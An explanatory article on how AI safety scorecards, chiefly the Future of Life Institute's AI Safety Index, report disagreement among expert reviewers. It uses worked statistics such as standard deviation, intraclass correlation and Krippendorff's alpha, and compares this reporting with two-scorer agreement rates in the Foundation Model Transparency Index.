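# How AI Safety Ratings Report Disagreement Among Their Expert Reviewers

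## What does an average grade hide about the panel that gave it?

An AI safety scorecard is a published set of grades that compares how AI developers handle the risks of their systems. Some scorecards rely on a small expert panel. The publisher gathers evidence on each company, each reviewer reads it and gives a domain grade for each area of practice, such as governance or risk assessment, and the publisher averages the results. One example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, chose seven experts to grade nine companies.

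Such a panel can publish four things. A final grade is the panel mean, the average of the reviewers' grades, usually converted to a letter. Quoted comments are excerpts the publisher picks from the reviewers' written justifications. A quotation shows that at least one reviewer held a view, but not whether the other six shared it. Grade dispersion is how far apart the reviewers' grades are for the same company and domain. A minority opinion is a view, stated with reasons, that fewer than half of the panel hold. Dispersion measures how much reviewers disagree and a minority opinion explains why, so neither can replace the other.

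A group writing a joint text can easily lose views that only one or two members hold. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study that questioned experts individually about two flame retardants, noted that expert opinion is often more diverse than consensus documents show. The individual questioning also revealed positions that very few experts held, such as an ethical case for restricting the chemicals before harm was fully proven.

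### Three panels with the same grade

On the US grade-point scale, an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Suppose three panels, each with seven reviewers, grade a company on this scale.

| Panel | Grades | Mean | Median | Range | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C+, C, C, C, C, C, C− | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
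| B | A, B, B, C, D, D, F | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.41 | 0.53 |
| C | C+, C+, C+, C+, C+, C+, F | 1.97 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

If the publisher rounds to the nearest letter, all three panels publish a C. (The Future of Life Institute appears to round down, since a score of 2.28 is a C in its index. On that rule Panel C would publish a C−, and A and B would still look identical.)

Panel A's average grade fairly reflects what its reviewers thought. In Panel B, only one of the seven reviewers gave a C, while three thought the company was good or excellent and three thought it was poor or failing. Panel C was nearly unanimous apart from one outlier, a grade far from the rest, and none of its reviewers gave the published C. That panel's median, the middle grade when the grades are listed in order, is C+.

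There is still a case for preferring the median, because letter grades are ordinal data. They have an order, but nobody knows whether the step from D to C is as large as the step from C to B. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, argue that a mean of such data is not meaningful and that a report should give only the median and the most frequent grade. The grade-point scale, for example, puts an F 0.7 below a D−, more than twice the step from D− to D, so an F lowers the mean disproportionately. If the outlier in Panel C had been a D− instead of an F, the mean would have been 2.07. But the median is the same for Panels A and B, so it hides the difference between them.

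The two panels differ in dispersion. The range, which is the highest grade minus the lowest, is easy to grasp, but it depends on only two reviewers, and one outlier can determine it. The standard deviation uses every grade. Calculating it involves squaring each grade's difference from the panel mean, adding the squares, dividing by the number of reviewers minus one, and taking the square root. For Panel B, the squared differences are 4, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 4. They add up to 12, dividing by 6 gives 2, and the square root of 2 is 1.41. A typical reviewer on Panel B is therefore well over a full letter grade from the published result, compared with less than a fifth of a letter on Panel A.

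Unlike the standard deviation, the standard error measures how precisely a sample estimates the mean of the population it was drawn from. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of blood sugar readings from 36 randomly selected residents of a city. Their mean is 106 milligrams per decilitre and their standard deviation is 30, so the standard error is 30 divided by 6, or 5. If a researcher repeatedly drew new random groups of 36, the means of those groups would vary around the city's true mean with a standard deviation of about 5.

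The publisher invited people it respected, and some of them accepted, so the seven reviewers are not a random sample of all qualified experts. The 0.53 for Panel B would describe how the mean might vary if panels were repeatedly drawn at random. A publisher may want to treat its seven reviewers as stand-ins for the wider field, but then the larger uncertainty comes from how it chose them, and the formula does not include that. The standard deviation does not depend on random sampling, because it describes only the spread among these seven reviewers.

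With seven reviewers, the standard error is always about 38 percent of the standard deviation, so a scorecard that used the standard error and printed "2.0 ± 0.53" would make Panel B look much more united than it was. Habibzadeh remarks that many authors report the standard error to make their data look less variable.

### Severity and disagreement about order

Two reviewers can disagree on every company's grade and still agree on which company is best. Reviewer severity is the tendency to grade every company lower or higher than other reviewers do. The table below shows Reviewer 1's grades for three companies alongside two versions of Reviewer 2. The first version ranks the companies in the same order as Reviewer 1 but grades more severely. The second is no more severe than Reviewer 1 but ranks the companies in a different order.

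| Company | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2, severe | Mean | Reviewer 2, different order | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | B (3.0) | C (2.0) | 2.5 | C (2.0) | 2.5 |
| Y | C (2.0) | D (1.0) | 1.5 | B (3.0) | 2.5 |
| Z | D (1.0) | F (0) | 0.5 | D (1.0) | 1.0 |

Disagreement between reviewers threatens a ranking only when they disagree about the order of the companies. The severe reviewer grades every company a full letter below Reviewer 1, but both rank the companies in the same order, so the ranking by mean matches theirs. The other version of Reviewer 2 disagrees with Reviewer 1 less in total, giving Z the same grade and differing by one letter on the other two, but the mean no longer puts Company X ahead.

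How severely reviewers grade still affects the letter grades themselves. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) write in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* that systematic differences between raters have little effect on who comes top or bottom as long as the raters are consistent, but that comparing the average with a fixed standard requires raters who agree in absolute terms. A severe panel can therefore still show that Company X leads the industry, but a claim that the whole industry is failing may depend on who sat on the panel.

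The protection for rankings also requires every reviewer to grade every company. Medical examiners call severe markers hawks and lenient ones doves, and McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, measured the difference in the clinical examination for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. Two examiners watched each encounter and marked it without conferring, so a steady gap between their marks could only come from the examiners. Across 10,145 candidates, differences in severity accounted for 12 percent of the variation in marks from the main sources. Candidates met different examiners, so their results depended partly on luck. Adjusting for severity would have changed 2.6 percent of candidates' results from fail to pass and 1.5 percent from pass to fail. Luck would affect a scorecard in the same way if a hawk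 graded five companies and skipped four. A reviewer who skips a whole domain does less harm, because every company loses the same grader.

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) gives a reason to keep reviewers' grades instead of reducing them to rankings. Even if reviewers distort the scale in arbitrary and unknown ways, its methods for combining their grades beat any method that uses the rankings alone.

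### Inter-rater reliability

The standard deviation describes the grades for one company. To describe a whole scorecard, statisticians use inter-rater reliability, a statistic for how consistently different reviewers score the same items. The most common version is the intraclass correlation. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give its basic form, which for a scorecard reads:

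intraclass correlation = variance between companies ÷ (variance between companies + unwanted variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The figure is the share of the total variance in the grades that comes from real differences between the companies. It is close to 1 if the reviewers agree and the companies differ. It is 0.5 if real differences account for half the variance, and Liljequist and colleagues regard anything lower as evidently poor.

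The "absolute agreement" version counts differences in severity as unwanted variance and includes them in the denominator, while the "consistency" version leaves them out. For Reviewer 1 and the severe Reviewer 2, the variance between companies is 1, the variance from severity is 0.5, and there is no other variance. Absolute agreement is then 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, and consistency is a perfect 1. When Reviewer 2 instead ranks the companies in a different order, consistency drops to 0.5. A large gap between the two versions is therefore a sign that the reviewers differ in severity, and Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both when it appears.

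The intraclass correlation can be low even when reviewers agree, because it measures reliability. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* defines reliability as the ability to distinguish between the things measured, and agreement as the degree to which the scores are identical. If seven reviewers gave every company something close to a C, they would agree almost perfectly, but the intraclass correlation would still be low because the companies' scores would hardly vary. A small scorecard may also have too few items. Geijer and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 30 varied items and three raters, and a scorecard with nine companies has only nine items per domain.

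A high reliability figure can also mislead, because some statistics describe the panel's average and others describe a single reviewer. Adding reviewers makes the average more reliable, even if the reviewers agree no more than before. Kramer and colleagues cite work on ratings of facial attractiveness in which Cronbach's alpha, a widely used statistic for averages, was 0.95 even though personal taste contributed as much to the ratings as shared taste did.

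Krippendorff's alpha, a separate measure despite its name, suits the messy data of expert panels. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the reviewers agree no more than they would if they assigned grades at random. A value below 0 means they disagree more than expected by chance, either because the sample is small or because they disagree systematically. The correction for chance can lower the score sharply. In one of the paper's examples, two observers make yes-or-no judgments on ten items and agree on six, but alpha is only 0.095.

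The measure works with any number of reviewers and with missing grades, which is useful when experts skip domains outside their field. It can also take the order of letter grades into account, so that a C against a C+ counts as a smaller disagreement than a C against an A. Krippendorff gives an example with four observers and twelve items, in which seven of the 48 values are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if all mismatches count equally and 0.815 if near misses count for less.

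Alpha has one weakness that matters for scorecards. It does not separate systematic bias from random effects, as Geijer and colleagues point out. The two versions of Reviewer 2, for example, produce nearly the same alpha. If grade points are treated as evenly spaced, it is 0.55 with the severe reviewer, who leaves the ranking intact, and 0.58 with the one who overturns it.

### Error, weighting and values

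All these statistics measure how much reviewers differ. The reasons can be of quite different sorts, and they call for different remedies.

Some differences between reviewers' grades are errors. A reviewer may miss the page where a company describes its outside testing, or confuse two versions of a policy, and would change the grade if shown the document. Inconsistency is also a type of error, and can be detected by having the same person grade the same material twice. Kramer and colleagues note that when raters don't agree with their own earlier judgments, this limits how far anyone else can agree with them.

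Other reviewers read the same evidence correctly but weight it differently. One may give the most weight to a detailed safety plan, another to the record of incidents. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) quotes Lee's 2015 observation that reviewers of scientific work differ in such weightings even when they receive identical instructions. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, estimated the effect of these differences at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers score each paper on contribution, soundness and presentation and give an overall rating. They worked out how the reviewers as a community turn the three scores into a rating, then applied that common rule to each reviewer's own scores. Under a simplified model of the conference's decisions, this changed nearly 16 percent of the outcomes. Some of those changes may reflect merits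 that the three criteria do not capture, so the figure is better read as a rough estimate of the effect than as a count of wrong decisions.

The remaining differences concern values, such as what a company owes the public or how much risk is acceptable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this among three psychiatrists who graded 360 chatbot responses to mental-health prompts, using a shared rubric after a 90-minute joint training session. On how well the response set out the limits of an AI system, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the responses 2 points out of 5. Another gave 170 responses a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2.

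Judging by the grades alone, one psychiatrist seems strict and the other lenient, but interviews showed that they were applying different standards. The stricter one gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. Their grades on those 163 responses average 3, which was neither psychiatrist's judgment. The study had only three raters, and each graded every response once, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from ordinary inconsistency. But the interviews make it hard to call the gap a mistake, and more training would have closed it only if one psychiatrist had given up a considered position.

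*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, similarly found that large differences among its experts may reflect schools of thought within a field, and that it can be better to keep their views separate and work out what each implies for the decision. For Panel C, that choice depends on why one reviewer gave an F. If the reviewer overlooked a document that the other six had read, the grade should be corrected, and the panel publishes a C+. If the reviewer had read everything and believes that no company should pass without proof that it can control its systems, the grade needs no correction, and a mean of 1.97 combines answers to two different questions.

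## What does the AI Safety Index publish about disagreement among its reviewers?

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute publishes the mean of its reviewers' grades, quotations from their comments, and occasional remarks about how many reviewers held a view. It does not publish the range, the standard deviation or individual reviewers' grades. For example, OpenAI received a C for Current Harms in July 2026, but readers cannot tell whether the reviewers were as united as Panel A or as split as Panel B.

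### From seven reviewers to one grade

The Summer 2026 edition names its seven reviewers. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng are professors who work on AI, Robert Trager directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute gave them evidence on nine companies, sorted under 37 indicators. Each indicator is a set of facts about one practice, such as how a company treats whistleblowers or whether it pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems. The indicators are grouped into six domains, with ten in Information Sharing, nine in Current Harms, six in Risk Assessment, and four each in Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability.

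Each reviewer gave each company one letter grade per domain, rather than grading each indicator, and decided how much each indicator should count. In Current Harms, four of the nine indicators are results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how a model behaves. Others cover privacy, military work and the company's response when its products allegedly hurt people. Reviewers who agree on all the evidence can still give different grades if, for example, one gives the most weight to the benchmarks and another to the wrongful-death lawsuits. The institute gave reviewers a grading scale with absolute standards, and a summary of relevant laws and voluntary codes as background, but it told them to use their own judgment and not to treat the summary as a rubric.

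Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. For each company, the institute averaged the grades within a domain and then averaged the six domain scores. The second step gives every domain equal weight, however many people graded it, so:

weight of one grade in the overall score = 1 ÷ (6 × number of reviewers who graded that domain)

Each grade makes up 1/42 of a company's overall score in a domain with seven graders, and 1/18 in a domain with three. This difference can decide whether a company passes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 0.65 overall, which is an F because a D− requires at least 0.7. It also got an F in Governance and Accountability, so at least one reviewer must have failed it there. If that reviewer had given it a D instead, xAI's overall score would have risen to about 0.71 with three graders in the domain, enough to pass, but only to 0.67 with seven.

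The Future of Life Institute does not publish the number of graders for any domain. The Winter 2025 edition gives only a minimum of three panellists, below which the institute did not count a domain. Its description of the 2026 grading does not include this rule.

The AI Safety Index doesn't explain why it keeps individual reviewers' grades secret. The executive summary of the 2026 report and the Future of Life Institute web page both describe the scores as averages "with individual grades kept confidential" without giving a reason, and the chapters on grading and limitations don't return to the subject. Reviewers who give a powerful company a failing grade may well want some protection, but this is a guess.

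The institute publishes the grading sheets that the reviewers read and the companies' survey answers, so a patient reader could grade the companies independently. It publishes only excerpts of the reviewers' written justifications.

### How one reviewer's comment becomes the panel's view

The 2026 report presents its findings three times. The domain findings cover the six domains and contain most of the quotations, the key findings at the front summarize them, and the conclusion uses them to call for action. Several comments that the domain findings attribute to one reviewer appear in the key findings or the conclusion as the view of the panel.

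The clearest case concerns promises to pause. Anthropic had pledged to pause on its own if its models came near specified danger levels. Under its revised safety framework it promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute first attributes to a single reviewer the view that this retreat "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The attribution then changes, as does the target:

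| Where the view appears | Who holds it | Whose conduct it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Domain findings | "One reviewer" | Anthropic |
| Key findings | "Reviewers" | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta |
| Conclusion | "The panel" | The same four companies |
| Press report by Axios | "The panel" | The same four companies |

The quotation marks are also gone by the conclusion, so the words read like a position the panel adopted. The last row comes from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, which closely follows the institute's own summary. A reporter would have had to read to page 19 of the full report to find the original attribution.

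The broader complaint probably had more than one supporter. In the domain findings, the Future of Life Institute also cites a reviewer on OpenAI's weakened commitments, and says "reviewers" criticized all the developers for excusing themselves from strict rules if their competitors don't follow them. Russell writes in a signed comment on the institute's web page that companies have backed away from earlier commitments. But the specific claim that Anthropic's retreat damaged safety frameworks across the industry has only one known supporter. The other six reviewers may have agreed, disagreed or never considered it, and their silence tells us little because written justifications were optional.

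The same key finding contains a second quotation, "moving goalpost", which the Future of Life Institute also credits to "reviewers". The phrase does not appear in the domain findings, so nobody outside the institute can tell whether one reviewer wrote it or five did. The institute's two-page summary prints it as "moving goalposts" and Axios as "moving the goalposts", both harmless corrections.

A verdict on Anthropic's plans for existential safety, meaning the control of AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities, changed even more. In the Future of Life Institute's domain findings, one reviewer calls the company's mitigation plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The key findings drop the word "sensible" and say that "panelists" judged efforts by four companies to be "entirely inadequate": Anthropic's classifiers, OpenAI's call for new governance institutions, Google DeepMind's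 monitoring commitments and Meta's provisions on loss of control. The key findings keep some of the balance by calling these efforts "constructive". But the reviewer was judging a plan, and most of the listed efforts are individual measures that nobody would expect to be adequate alone.

Another remark, "detection is not prevention", also comes from one reviewer, who argued at length against relying mainly on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because finding a problem does not stop it. The key findings apply the same phrase to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The domain findings give a different objection to that method, which is that the written reasoning may be a product of later training that does not show how the model reached its answer. The institute also advises Anthropic to treat prevention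 as seriously as interpretability and detection, so one of the company's four recommendations may come from one person's argument.

Some of these differences in attribution may arise because the institute, which has all the comments, uses one reviewer's wording to represent a view that several expressed. The domain findings credit "multiple reviewers" with the words "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and several people are unlikely to have typed the same phrase. The key findings could therefore be right and the domain findings too cautious. But readers can't check this, and the two attributions can't both be a good guide to how many reviewers held the view.

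Combining the reviewers' comments may also have hidden a disagreement. According to the domain findings, the three best companies in Existential Safety have "no explicit safety strategy". The next sentence cites the reviewer who finds Anthropic's plan sensible but inadequate. Both opinions lead to a low grade, but they imply different advice about whether a company should write a strategy or extend the one it has. Perhaps one person wrote both comments and used the words loosely, or perhaps two reviewers read the same evidence differently and the average conceals it.

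In the conclusion, the institute also attributes policy positions to the panel. It writes that panellists want companies to honour their promises to pause regardless of what competitors do, that the panel wants rigorous enforcement of an Illinois audit law and the EU AI Act, and that the panel no longer considers self-governance a credible basis for safety. Seven experts could easily differ on these questions. The domain findings don't quote anyone on how to enforce either law, and the published description of the grading mentions no meeting, vote or joint statement through which the panel could have taken a position.

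### The panel in the press

Journalists mostly follow the index in describing the reviewers as a group, and they have little other information to use. Future of Life Institute staff announced the first edition, in 2024, with a headline that credited the finding of significant safety gaps to "AI experts". A year later, Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, quoted the institute's president on how the reviewers had reacted as a group. Among the headlines about the 2026 edition that the institute lists on its website, one ends in "Experts Warn". Others attribute the warning to a think tank or a study, which is safer because the institute stands behind its own report.

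News coverage cannot show how much the reviewers disagreed about a company, because the institute does not publish that information. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reprinted the 2024 letter grades for every domain and the overall scores to two decimal places. Readers could see that Meta had scored 0.65, just below a D−, but not whether every reviewer had been close to failing the company or some had passed it comfortably.

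Axios reported that the reviewers assigned grades across 37 indicators, which wrongly suggests that each reviewer made 37 separate judgments of each company. Each gave a company at most six grades. Axios also reported that several reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. If the reviewers broadly agree about the danger, their grades may be close together while other experts disagree, so even a published spread of grades might not show how divided experts are in general.

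### The disagreement that the institute does report

The domain findings give some limited information about differences among reviewers, because the Future of Life Institute often attributes a comment to "one reviewer", "two reviewers" or "several reviewers". In Risk Assessment, for instance, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the broadest set of risks, while one praised Anthropic's tests for scheming, misalignment and the ability to do AI research autonomously. Both companies and Google DeepMind got a C+ in that domain, and the key findings put OpenAI first, but the reviewers may have had different favourites.

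The AI Safety Index gives these counts without the total number of reviewers who graded each domain, so a reader can't tell whether a quoted view was held by a majority or a minority. For example, "two reviewers" would be a majority if three people graded Risk Assessment, but a minority if seven did, unless others agreed without writing it down.

The 2026 report explicitly states that "reviewers diverged" in only one passage, about Governance and Accountability at companies that disclose very little. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of whistleblowers or of retaliation against them. The reviewers seem to have disagreed about whether a company that reveals nothing should get a failing grade or some credit for having no known incidents.

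The passage gives the two positions and some of the reasoning, which is more than most of the report offers, but it omits how many reviewers held each position and how the disagreement affected the grades. All three companies got an F, which covers every mean below 0.7 because the institute rounds down. Five graders could produce that result with five Fs, or with four Fs and a B, which average 0.6.

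The chapter on limitations discusses disagreement only in general terms. The Future of Life Institute concedes that "panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments" and that letting experts weight the indicators as they see fit conflicts with full consistency between reviewers and domains. The earlier Summer 2025 edition stated the second point more bluntly, warning that flexible weighting "may introduce inconsistencies". Neither edition estimates how large the inconsistencies are, although the institute has the grades needed to do so.

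The same chapter also has the best example of how to report one reviewer's criticism. The Future of Life Institute quotes an objection that the Current Harms domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", attributes it to one reviewer and accepts it. The Institute lists harms that benchmarks miss, such as self-harm, AI-associated psychosis and environmental damage, and says it intends to broaden the domain.

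### Earlier editions

The institute has published four editions. None includes a range, a standard deviation or a full set of individual grades, but they differ in the indirect evidence of disagreement they provide.

| Edition | Reviewers | Individual grades | Signed comments | Results by domain | Stated disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 7 | Not mentioned on the summary page | Bengio, Krueger, Russell | Letters | None on the summary page |
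| Summer 2025 | 6 | Confidential | None in the report | Letters and scores | None |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | Confidential | None in the report | Letters and scores | On watermarking and model weights |
| Summer 2026 | 7 | Confidential | Krueger and Russell, on the website | Letters | On companies with little evidence |

Signed comments show who holds a view, but there have been few, and most criticise the companies. On the Future of Life Institute's 2024 summary page, Krueger called it "horrifying" that companies whose leaders warn of human extinction have no strategy to avert it. Russell doubted that the current approach to AI could ever support the necessary guarantees, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio praised evaluations like the index. In 2026, Krueger called the lack of credible plans "scandalous", and Russell acknowledged some good safety work but criticised the companies' retreat.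 None of the signed comments disputes a grade or defends one against a colleague.

In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute was more careful to attribute single reviewers' comments than it was a year later. One reviewer had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time. Another comment was that no company had a "coherent, actionable plan" for controlling human-level AI. The institute repeats both comments in the key findings and the conclusion and attributes them each time to one reviewer or one expert, so even a short summary can report how many reviewers made a comment.

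The institute also let slip part of a confidential grade. It reported that the panellist with "very low confidence" had given Anthropic the highest score of all the companies in Risk Assessment, and it referred to "her assessment". Three of the six reviewers were women, so the pronoun narrowed the possible authors from six to three. But the detail is informative, because it shows that the top grade in the domain came with serious doubts about the whole industry.

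The Winter 2025 edition contains two explicit differences of opinion. The Future of Life Institute reported praise for Google's watermarks, which mark content as AI-generated, and added that one reviewer was concerned that the company had chosen not to make them accessible to users. The index also treated the release of model weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run and modify a model, as support for outside safety research, but two reviewers asked whether releasing frontier models' weights does more harm than good. The dispute continued in 2026, when the French company Mistral, which releases its weights, complained to Axios that the index penalises open models. The published grades don't show how individual reviewers treat the release of weights.

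The Winter 2025 edition also has a milder case in which one reviewer's view may have been reported as the view of several. One reviewer described OpenAI's new corporate structure as "not optimal" but "far better than expected". In the list of companies' progress, the institute writes that "reviewers" consider a public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI had adopted, better than a purely commercial one. That statement may be based on the same comment or on others that the institute did not quote.

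### What the domain scores give away

The two 2025 editions printed domain scores to two decimal places, and readers can infer more about the panel from these scores than the institute states. Every letter grade is worth a multiple of 0.1 grade points, so any sum of grades is also a multiple of 0.1. Multiplying a published mean by the correct number of graders must therefore give a multiple of 0.1, apart from rounding.

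The domain scores in the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index can indicate how many reviewers graded a domain, assuming that grades have at most one decimal place, every reviewer graded every company, and the institute rounded averages in the ordinary way. In Governance and Accountability, Anthropic scored 2.82 and OpenAI scored 2.54. Five reviewers could have produced these averages with grades totaling 14.1 and 12.7, and five also fits the other six companies' scores. Four reviewers could not have produced OpenAI's score, because the nearest averages available to them are 2.525 and 2.55. Five is the only number up to eight that fits every score in the domain. The same reasoning gives six reviewers for Existential Safety, while the Current Harms scores fit three, six or seven.

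In the Information Sharing domain, seven of the eight scores are consistent with five reviewers, but Meta's 0.85, the lowest, is not. It is consistent with four, so one reviewer may have graded the other companies and skipped Meta. The score could also be a misprint. If a reviewer did skip Meta, the company's grade depended partly on how harshly that reviewer tends to grade.

Near the bottom of the scale, readers can work out the spread of grades from the scores. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.00 in Existential Safety, so every reviewer must have given them an F. Meta and Z.ai scored 0.33. With six reviewers, each company's grades must add up to 2.0, and only three combinations do that: one C and five Fs, two Ds and four Fs, or a D+, a D− and four Fs. At least one reviewer gave each of these two companies a D or better. All four companies, along with xAI at 0.40, have a published grade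 of F, but the reviewers were unanimous only about DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

The Summer 2025 scores suggest that fewer than the panel's six experts graded most domains. In four of the six domains, all 28 scores published by the Future of Life Institute are multiples of 0.05. Averaging two graders' marks always gives a multiple of 0.05, but four or six graders would be very unlikely to produce only such scores, so these domains probably had two graders each. The Existential Safety scores are consistent with three graders. In Information Sharing, every score equals the value of a letter grade, as would happen with a single grader or a group that agreed on every company. The institute refers to "reviewers" in all of these domains and does not confirm any of these numbers.

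When a score averages two reviewers' grades, readers can sometimes work out both grades. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company that the index now lists as Z.ai, scored 0.35 in Risk Assessment, which can only be a D− and an F. Other scores fit several pairs of grades. xAI's 1.85 in Governance and Accountability could be a C and a C−, a B− and a D, a B and a D−, or an A− and an F, so its reviewers may have nearly agreed or disagreed almost completely.

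The 2026 edition gives only letter grades for the domains, so this arithmetic no longer works. With the rule about three panellists also missing, readers know less about who determined a domain grade than they did in December 2025.

### Where the text and the table conflict

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 report contains two discrepancies. One is OpenAI's overall grade, which is a C+ in the text of the results but a C in the table, both with a score of 2.28. If the institute rounded as it did elsewhere, the table must be right, because a C+ starts at 2.3. OpenAI earned a C+ in the previous edition with a score of 2.31, so the grade in the text may be left over from then. Readers can resolve this discrepancy with the overall score and the grading scale, without the reviewers' individual grades.

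The other discrepancy concerns the best grade in Existential Safety. According to the key findings, no company exceeds a C−, but the highest grade in the table is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. The statement in the key findings is technically true, but it suggests that some company got a C−. The overall scores can't show whether one did. Anthropic's published score of 2.66 fits either grade, because its six letter grades allow an overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90 if its Existential Safety grade was a D+, and from 2.62 to just under 2.95 if it was a C−.

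An unrounded domain score would show which grade is correct when the index gives two different ones. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek a D for Current Harms in the summary table but a D− in the domain findings. The score of 0.85 beside the D− showed that the D− was correct.

Individual grades would also let readers redo the averages and catch errors the institute made in calculating the domain scores. The domain scores would be enough to catch slips like those in the 2026 report. Publishing them would do little to compromise reviewers' confidentiality as long as enough people graded each domain, though an average of two grades can reveal both, as Zhipu AI's 0.35 shows.

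## Do other ratings of AI developers show where their raters disagreed?

At best, other ratings of AI developers tell readers how often the raters disagreed, but not where. For most of them, a small research team, rather than a panel of outside experts, scores each company on a long list of specific criteria, settles its differences in discussion, and publishes one reconciled score for each item. That score can be the same whether or not the raters initially disagreed, whereas a single F still lowers an average.

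### Two scorers and an agreement rate

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual scorecard of how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large models on which many AI products are built. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the computing power it used to train a model. For the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two researchers independently scored ten companies on every indicator. They gave the same score in 85.2 percent of the 1,000 cases and discussed the other 148 until they agreed.

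The 2023 paper also reports Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters that corrects for chance, much as Krippendorff's alpha does:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.67, which implies that two people who awarded points at random, but as often as these researchers did, would have agreed on about 55 percent of the items. The researchers agreed on 85 percent, which is about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

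The team has kept the same procedure since. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports almost the same agreement rate for 14 companies, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher rate for 13.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to promises that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors also work on the Transparency Index. The study splits eight commitments, on topics such as security and watermarking, into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two authors scored every company independently and gave a source and a quotation for each score. All four then discussed any scores that differed.

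| Study | Items scored | Initial disagreements | Agreement | Average disagreements per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 14.8 of 100 |
| *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | 14.7 of 100 |
| Wan and colleagues, 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 10.6 of 100 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 480 | 117 | 75.6% | 7.3 of 30 |

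Wang and colleagues describe their 75.6 percent agreement as "substantial", which is generous. With yes-or-no scores and that rate, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, cannot exceed 0.54, however the two scorers distributed their points. The 2023 Transparency Index calls its kappa of 0.67 substantial, but 0.54 is only moderate on the same scale. Kappa for the 2025 Transparency Index would be about 0.75 if both scorers awarded points as often as the initial scores suggest, so the improvement on 2023 is probably not due to chance agreement.

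Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others more specific, so the scorers did not necessarily become more skilled. For example, in earlier editions a company earned a point for any clear description of several things its model could do. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimized for in the later stages of training. Two people are more likely to agree on whether such a list exists than on whether a description is clear.

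A ranking can be uncertain even when scorers agree on most indicators. In the White House study, OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. The scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company on average, so the order of the top four may depend on how they resolved those disagreements in discussion. The disagreements may have been concentrated among companies that publish less, in which case the order of the top four is more certain. Disagreements are much less likely to account for the gap between OpenAI and Apple, which met only four indicators.

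The Transparency Index has a similar pattern. In 2025, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, so disputed items could not plausibly change their order. But seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored between 26 and 46, with an average gap of about three points between adjacent scores. The scorers disagreed on more than ten points per company before discussing them.

An overall rate also doesn't show which indicators the scorers disagreed on. Nearly all of the 138 disagreements in 2025 could concern 11 badly worded indicators that the scorers read differently for almost every company. The team could then remove most of the disagreement by rewriting those 11, but better wording in a few places would do little if the disagreements are scattered over all 100 indicators. A list of the disputed items would show which is the case, but Wan and colleagues give only the total when they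 describe their scoring.

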